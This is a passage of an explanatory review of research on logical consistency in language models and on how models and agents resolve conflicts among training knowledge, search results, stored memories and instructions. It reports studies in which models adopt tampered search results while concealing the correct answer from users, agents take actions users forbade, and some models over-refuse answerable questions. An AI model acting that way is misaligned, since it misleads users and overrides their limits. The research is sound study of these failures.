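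Lin and colleagues traced the conflicts to several causes. Some models gave different dates for the same event on different occasions, or tended to answer "before". Some analysed B relative to A when the question was about A relative to B, and did not reverse the result. Many mishandled negative longitudes when comparing how far east or west places were.

Teaching the models the facts didn't make them consistent. Further training on dates and positions raised Llama-3-8B's factual accuracy about the artworks from 15% to 80%, but lowered its inconsistency score by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B also learned more facts, but its inconsistency increased in every task. These were small models, but the result supports the argument that training a model on separate answers doesn't ensure that the answers are consistent with each other.

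### Models tested in 2026

The leading models now rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) put 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, to 16 mainstream models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 20 times each. Another model then grouped the replies to each question, separating those that one speaker could not sincerely hold together. All 20 replies were compatible for 71 to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. When they were not, most of them usually still fell into one group.

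A smaller test in the same study used 20 questions, mostly about everyday facts, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories and whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. The researchers asked each question three times, once neutrally and twice with an irrelevant addition, such as that the user hoped the answer was yes or no. Every mainstream model gave 60 replies and took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of the models did so on all 20.

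Graham and colleagues chose questions that are clear and have an obvious answer or high stakes. This was meant to exclude variation that isn't incoherence, such as when a model reads an ambiguous question in two ways or has no preference between two options. Their result is therefore good evidence that earlier studies counted some harmless variation as contradiction, but it doesn't show that the models are consistent about harder or more obscure matters.

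Further training can also easily damage this consistency. After training on examples of insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave incompatible answers to all 20 questions. Versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics also became less consistent, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary material prevented this.

Whether larger models are more consistent depends partly on the measure. Alexander Hägele and colleagues reported that random variation accounts for a growing share of models' errors as the models get larger. Graham and colleagues object to using that share as a measure of incoherence. Under it, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, 1, because its only error is random, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. They applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two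 answers to the same question disagree, and found that the largest model was less inconsistent than the smallest in all three model families they examined.

Negation remains harder than repetition. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built 350 families of five questions. One family starts with a rule, that rain makes the ground wet, and the fact that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The answer is yes. Its other members include these:

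- The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. The answer is still yes.
- The question becomes "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" The answer is still yes.
- The question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" The answer is now no.

GPT-5.4-mini, with its extended reasoning switched off, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If it had been 98.9% accurate on every version and its errors had been independent, it would have got about 95% of the families right. The larger GPT-5.4 got 86.6% right, and the older o4-mini got 96.9%. Rewording a question in the passive voice caused little trouble, so the failures came mostly from the logical changes.

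Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 rose from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on those with "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count such families as inconsistent, but a model that answers yes to one version and declines to answer another has been too cautious and hasn't contradicted itself.

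Open-ended questions can be harder still. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to both contradicts itself, if its answers are taken literally. After answering the first question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the second 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time.

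The higher a model's confidence in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four smaller models to find out why. When negation worked, the word "not" weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that favour some other city. With a very well-known fact, the weakening can be too slight to change the answer. This mechanism differs from the usual account of human understanding, in which a person uses the known answer to work out what to exclude.

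The low contradiction rates that Graham and colleagues found are compatible with these failures. Their additions did not change the question's logical form, and their models could answer at any length. People also seldom ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so the failure probably matters more in instructions and rules, where "not" is common, than in casual questions about geography.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a model is given a news source's track record and assigns a 70% chance that the source is careful. It gives the source's latest claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. The claim's overall probability must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the model gives 85% when asked for that probability directly, its answers are incoherent.

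Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. Some models' answers varied with the wording, which averaging would help to correct. Others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had gaps that persisted across wordings. Reasoning for longer did not make a model more coherent.

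By asking a model for the same probability in two ways, a program can detect many unreliable answers without knowing the truth. When a model's two estimates were far apart, the error in its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. This is partly because two different estimates of the same probability can't both be right.

Models can also respond cautiously to circular rules. Suppose one rule turns the lamp on if the fan is off, and another turns the fan on if the lamp is off. These rules have two consistent solutions, one with only the lamp on and one with only the fan on. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave two leading models artificial problems with such circles, without instructions on how to treat them. It found that the models asserted only what held in every consistent solution, known in default logic as the sceptical conclusions.

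### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Someone who wants to reason formally from a model's knowledge needs a logic that can survive its contradictions. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a system they first presented in 2025. It puts a language model in the place of the people who enter data into Belnap's computer. For each basic statement, one prompt asks the model whether it can verify the statement, and a separate prompt asks whether it can refute it. The two replies form a pair:

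| | Can refute it | Cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify it** | both true and false | true only |
| **Cannot verify it** | false only | neither |

The system passes these pairs to a program that reasons in a paraconsistent logic related to Belnap's. Allen and colleagues show a session that uses GPT-4o:

1. The user enters "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is a human". The reasoner derives "Socrates is mortal", and GPT-4o has no objection.
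2. The user enters "Socrates is a pig".
3. The system asks GPT-4o whether it can verify this, and it can't. Asked separately, it can refute it.
4. The reasoner keeps the user's statement and adds a record that the model refutes it.
5. The user asks for a check. The reasoner reports one conflict and confirms that its stored statements are still usable together.

Despite the conflict between the user and the model, the reasoner doesn't conclude that Socrates is immortal. The model contradicts itself when it both verifies and refutes the same statement.

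Language models often contradicted themselves in the evaluation. The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and 400 to short factual questions. Half of the answers were correct. The three larger models verified and also refuted about 30% of the answers, and did neither for about 11%. The system gives a verdict only on the rest.

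It did better on those than a model that had to label every answer true or false. For the larger models, macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false statements, rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on the science questions and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the factual ones. But the system gave verdicts on only 59% and 58% of the answers, whereas the simpler method judged all of them, so some of the gain must come from skipping difficult cases. A fairer comparison would be with a model that could also decline to judge about 40% of the answers, such as those it was least confident about.

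The conflicts may also depend on how the system asks the model. A model told to look for a refutation may produce one to comply, much as a sycophantic model agrees with its user. Allen and colleagues instead treat verifying and refuting the same answer as a contradiction in the model's own knowledge. The rates differed greatly between makers. On the factual questions, with one kind of prompt, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers, and Claude models 20%. Nobody has yet reported this test on the models of late 2026.

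A larger demonstration used 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. The researchers deliberately included some false rules, such as one stating that opioids are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts, 25 of them about opioids, and continued to work with the remaining statements. This is a useful way to find errors that don't contradict anything else in a knowledge base. But because the researchers planted the false rules, the demonstration gives little evidence of how many errors the system would find, or how many false alarms it would raise, in a real medical database.

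Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoner is sound (everything it derives follows in its logic) and complete (it can derive everything that follows). The proof assumes that each basic statement keeps the same pair of values throughout. The system guarantees this by asking the language model about a statement several times, taking the majority reply, and storing the result permanently. The proof also assumes that the model receives a faithful version of each statement, so a predicate with an obscure name can cause problems.

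The theorem holds whether or not the model's replies are true. It would hold even if coin tosses supplied the values, as long as someone tossed only once for each statement and recorded the result. If GPT-4o verifies a false statement, the reasoner will draw false conclusions from it, as it would from a false entry in any other knowledge base. Storing the replies also hides some inconsistency, because the system never queries the model twice about the same statement and so can't detect a changed reply.

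## What do language-model systems do when their sources or instructions conflict?

The leading models now rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, but a model in use seldom relies only on what it learned in training. It also reads web pages, saved notes about the user, and instructions from several people. Conflicts can then arise in three places:

- Between what the model learned and what someone tells it. A model has learned that sushi comes from Japan, and a customer asks it to work out an import tariff on the assumption that sushi comes from Korea.
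- Between two documents or stored memories. A user who once told an assistant about cycling to work every day now mentions a broken leg.
- Between two instructions. A company tells its assistant to confirm every finished job with a report of at least 300 words, but the user has asked for one-sentence confirmations.

Instructions aren't true or false, so two of them conflict when no reply can follow both.

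### Learned knowledge against supplied text

To work out which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model must set aside one thing it has learned, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. This is a small case of belief revision. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025), Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder tested this kind of revision with yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would be right half the time. Each prompt included an instruction to assume that one event causes another. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

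| The assumption | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti to grow? | about 50% |

The models based their answers to the third kind of question sometimes on the assumption and sometimes on what they had learned. This was partly because one version of the prompt also invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. Given that instruction, a model could reasonably use what it had learned about rain and deserts and answer no.

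Training GPT-4o further on 160 worked examples raised its score on the second kind of question to about 90% but barely helped with the third. Yamin and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on artificial facts to see why. Further training first taught these models the shortcut of repeating whatever name appeared in the assumption. They never learned to ignore an assumption irrelevant to the question. Small models whose original training included such questions learned to handle every type.

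Systems that search the web often make the opposite mistake and trust their search results too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models look up answers to 418 factual questions, but rewrote the search results to contain a wrong answer. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor, the models gave it 68% of the time on average. On questions they could answer correctly without searching, they still gave it 56% of the time. When the wrong answer was an invented name or an absurd number, they gave it 37% of the time, and when it was the answer to an unrelated question, 13%. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the plausible wrong answer about half the time.

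Some of this deference is sensible. Someone who asks about the German chancellor wants to know who holds the office now, and a search result should usually outweigh year-old training data. But the answer to which animal first orbited the Earth doesn't change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika, and several switched to Albert II when given the altered results.

Plausibility helps reconcile the two studies. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models stick to what they learned more often when the supplied text is less plausible. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they also keep their own answers about well-known facts and defer to the text when they are less confident. A search result that names a recent chancellor is more plausible than an assumption that rain makes deserts grow.

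The apparent source matters too. When Yang and colleagues also gave models wrong results for arithmetic problems, the models accepted them much more often from a program that ran the models' code than from the user. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes an experiment by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct.

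Models seldom tell the user about such a conflict. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, some models stated the correct answer in their written reasoning but gave the altered answer in their reply, without warning the user.

### Documents and memories that disagree

Search results often conflict even when no one has tampered with them. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected real results for 458 questions, had experts classify the disagreements, and specified how a sensible person would respond to each type. The reply should use the newer figure when one page is out of date, and describe both sides when experts disagree, as they do about fasting for people with diabetes.

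Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 74% of the questions where a source was outdated or wrong, but to only 36% of those where the sources contained conflicting opinions. On questions of opinion, it usually gave just one view, or several with a strong bias towards one. A user who reads such a reply can't tell that the sources disagreed.

Stored memories are harder because the newer one may not mention the older. "I broke my leg" does not contradict "I cycle to work" without some common sense about legs and bicycles. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, hid 400 such pairs in long chat histories and asked three questions about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models they tested:

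| Question | Both memories concern the same fact | One fact undermines another |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| The user cycles every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest how to commute this week? | 71% | 55% |

The examples in the first column, which are about cycling, are of the harder type. In the easier type, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions signing a lease in Portland.

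The second question assumes the outdated fact, and the model usually accepted it, even though it could usually identify the change when asked directly. People often make such requests without intending them as a test. Gemini scored 55% overall and GPT-5.4 scored 16%.

Chao and colleagues sometimes count statements as conflicting when they could both be true. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later says that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday, and a careful assistant would ask.

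### Instructions that disagree

Developers usually want a model to rank its instructions by source. The *system message*, which contains standing instructions from the company running the service, should outrank the user, and the user should outrank text returned by a tool such as web search.

Laddha and colleagues tested how 14 models with downloadable weights handle conflicting instructions when the experimenters haven't trained them or told them which source counts for more. They had Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 small tasks containing such conflicts, and reviewed the tasks themselves. One instruction might ask for field names with capitals inside them (userName), and another for underscores (user_name). The researchers moved the same sentences between sources and positions, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies.

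The order of conflicting lines had a large effect. When both lines were in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that obeyed either, compared with only 23 to 63% when the lines were in separate messages. Every Qwen model followed the later line in most of its conflicts with the company's instruction, which came first. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, followed the company's instruction in 63% and 76% of these conflicts. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged, though the researchers searched for set phrases and will have missed some unusual wordings.

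In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) report better obedience than Laddha and colleagues did. On average, their 32 model configurations followed the system message over the user 85% of the time, and the user's request over text from a tool 70% of the time. The system messages stated rules, such as a ban on a certain word, and some told the model to resist attempts to override them. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the conflicting lines were equally plain requests, so a model could choose between them only by source and position. Overall scores in *IH-Benchmark* ranged from 33% to 98%.

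Language models don't share one policy for handling these conflicts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favour the system message, some favour the user, and some are unaffected by the source.

### When the system acts

An *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out tasks, such as sending emails or changing a database. If an agent follows the wrong source, it may act before the user can catch the mistake, whereas the user of a model that only answers questions gets a wrong answer and may still catch it.

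*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks in which the agent had to notice a conflict before acting. The sushi tariff is one of them, and most models calculated it for Korea. In other tasks, a customer's email address matched an account but their name did not, or a contact's details were out of date. An agent that missed these conflicts could reveal a stranger's records or write to an old address. No model was reliable on every type of task. For example, Gemini 3 Flash handled 80% of the contact tasks but only 7% of those with false assumptions about the world.

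Conflicting instructions can also both be legitimate. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested cases where users' saved preferences conflicted with developers' written procedures and there was no rule for which should take priority. The study ran three models on 52 scenarios under several conditions, for 1,383 runs in total. In one kind of scenario, the user had forbidden an action that the procedure required, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama-3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97% of runs, while GPT-OSS-20B refrained in 72%.

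In conflicts about facts and methods, all three models followed the developers' procedure more often when it was closer to the user's request. The output didn't mention the conflict in 89% of all runs and mentioned it in 5%; in the other 6%, the model stopped for clarification. Models almost never produced text alongside a tool call. This shows that users get no warning before the action, but they might still learn of the conflict afterwards, because many agents report only after a tool has finished.

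In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse the other or ask about it. For example, in the task it should complete, a document's own data and an official register might both list it as the 2024 version, while in the other task the register might list it as the 2025 version. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

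The best model passed 59.5% of the pairs. The 17 models averaged 28% on conflicting evidence, the hardest of eight categories, and 33% on conflicting requirements, the next hardest. They averaged 67% on missing tools, which were much easier to recognise. In the categories where the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received the result that should have stopped them.

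Models need to recognize a conflict before they act. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Agents were no more careful when an action would change something. Among the tasks they should have refused, they refused 63% of those that involved such an action and 62% of those that only asked for information.

### Ranking the sources

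The most common remedy is to tell the model which source takes priority. Database researchers likewise assign priorities to conflicting facts, but a database program always applies them, while a model only tends to. Laddha and colleagues numbered their instructions and told the models that the lower number takes priority. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning before it replied, followed the lower-numbered instruction in 98.5% of the replies that followed either one, but in only 87% of all usable replies. Even with just two priority levels, no model followed the correct order in at least 95% of its usable replies.

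Pandey added a sentence saying that developers' procedures take absolute precedence. GPT-OSS-20B then followed those procedures in 97 to 100% of the conflicts about facts, methods and format. But the same sentence led it to take actions the user had forbidden in 90% of runs, up from 28%, and it stopped to ask in only 7% of runs, down from 20%. One would expect fewer questions once a rule says whose instructions to follow, but someone who writes such a rule for mundane disputes may not realise that it also overrides a user's ban on deleting accounts.

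The database rules described earlier can rank facts by their content as well as their source. An agent could similarly rank a prohibition above an instruction to do something irreversible. Pandey defends this default by arguing that people can usually recover from a delay, but often not from the action.

Developers can also train the ranking into the model. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training in which half of the users' requests conflict with the system message, and the model earns a reward for working out which to obey. Such training depends on accurate scoring, but *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that most AI judges did significantly worse than random guessing on these conflicts, because they gave higher scores to replies that obeyed the user. A developer who used these judges to score training would teach the model to put the user's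 request above the system message.

### Looking for conflicts first

A second remedy is to check for conflicts in a separate step before answering. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a separate prompt to compare the latest message with earlier instructions, list any that conflict and identify which has precedence. The model then receives a warning before it replies. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) applies the same approach to facts. A program compares the model's internal knowledge with search results and writes a conflict report, and the model should state any uncertainty it can't resolve. This resembles active logic, in which a reasoner records a contradiction before deciding what to do about it, but a language model may miss even a direct contradiction between two statements.

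When Cattan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash name the type of conflict before replying, its share of appropriate replies about conflicting opinions rose from 36% to 73%. When they supplied the correct type, the share was 88%. Much of the remaining difficulty is in identifying the type, since the best model did so correctly only 65% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to verify what their tools returned led them to adopt fewer wrong answers from all three kinds of tool tested. The instruction did little harm to accuracy when the tools were right. Labelling a search result as low-reliability also helped, but less.

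### Keeping track of memories

Doyle's truth maintenance system kept the reasons for each belief so that it could withdraw whatever depended on a mistake. Designers of memory for language models have returned to part of this idea. *TEPA* (2026) deactivates a stored memory once newer evidence replaces it, so that later searches won't retrieve it. Chao and colleagues' system goes further. When a new memory arrives, a language model looks for older memories that the new one affects, even indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. If a user mentions a broken leg, for example, the system can stop treating a memory about the user's cycling as current that same day.

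With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score on their test from 9% to 68%. Two existing memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, scored 8% and 6% with the same model. Most of the improvement came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting requests that assumed them. On requests such as planning a commute, the combination scored only 32% and 43% for the two types of conflict, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

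An assistant sometimes needs to know where a memory came from as well as its date. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) uses five kinds of record about a person, including a profile, a planner, the person's own reports and a device log. A profile can be out of date, a planner can include things the person never gets around to doing, and a log can be incomplete. For example, someone's planner may list a run every Tuesday while their watch has recorded no run for a month. An assistant that stores only "runs on Tuesdays" can't tell whether this is a plan or a habit. Cyc's separate contexts serve a similar purpose to recording the source, but Cyc's designers had to create them in advance.

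### Asking, and checks outside the model

Asking the user is often the best response when there is no reason to prefer one source over the other, and it resembles the pause in Perlis's metacognitive loop. Agents rarely ask unprompted, and a written policy doesn't guarantee that they will. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a policy told agents to seek clarification when the evidence remained unresolved, yet the model that did best on the customer-service tasks still failed 27% of them. For identity checks, Lyu and colleagues recommend that ordinary software refuse access regardless of what the model concludes. Such a check works like a fixed rule in a database, so a persuasive message can't change its result.

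Other remedies have no counterpart in the formal tradition. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while it was running, and it followed the system message 53% of the time, up from 13%, on the four conflicts they tested. Developers can also move an instruction to where a model is more likely to follow it. In a logic, the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. AGM belief revision does favour the latest information, but it has no equivalent of a tendency to favour the first line of a message.

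### Why not flag every conflict?

An agent that reported every disagreement would mostly report harmless ones. Cattan and colleagues chose their collection to be rich in conflicts, yet the search results for 60% of the questions were equivalent or compatible. Short extracts about when Toyota began give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles refer to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a car. A system that announced a conflict here would mislead the user. Asking Gemini to look for conflicts had this side effect. When there was no conflict to find, its share of appropriate replies fell from 78% to 75% or 71%, depending on the method.

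When real conflicts are rare, most of an agent's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict, and an agent flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 45 justified flags and 95 false ones, so about two in three interrupt the user needlessly. Users who keep getting needless questions may start to approve everything without reading.

Liu and colleagues' paired tasks show that current models trade off holding back when they should against going ahead when they should. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at holding back, doing so in 79% of the cases where it should have, but it went ahead in only 76.5% of the cases where that was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly held back in 65% and went ahead in 90.5%. The two models passed almost exactly the same share of pairs.

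These objections apply more strongly to stopping to ask than to mentioning a conflict afterwards. An agent that has deployed a program to the company's new server can mention in one sentence that the old one was in the user's saved notes. The user can then ignore this or correct the mistake. If the agent is about to delete an account, mentioning the conflict afterwards is no use, so it may be worth asking first even if the question usually proves unnecessary.
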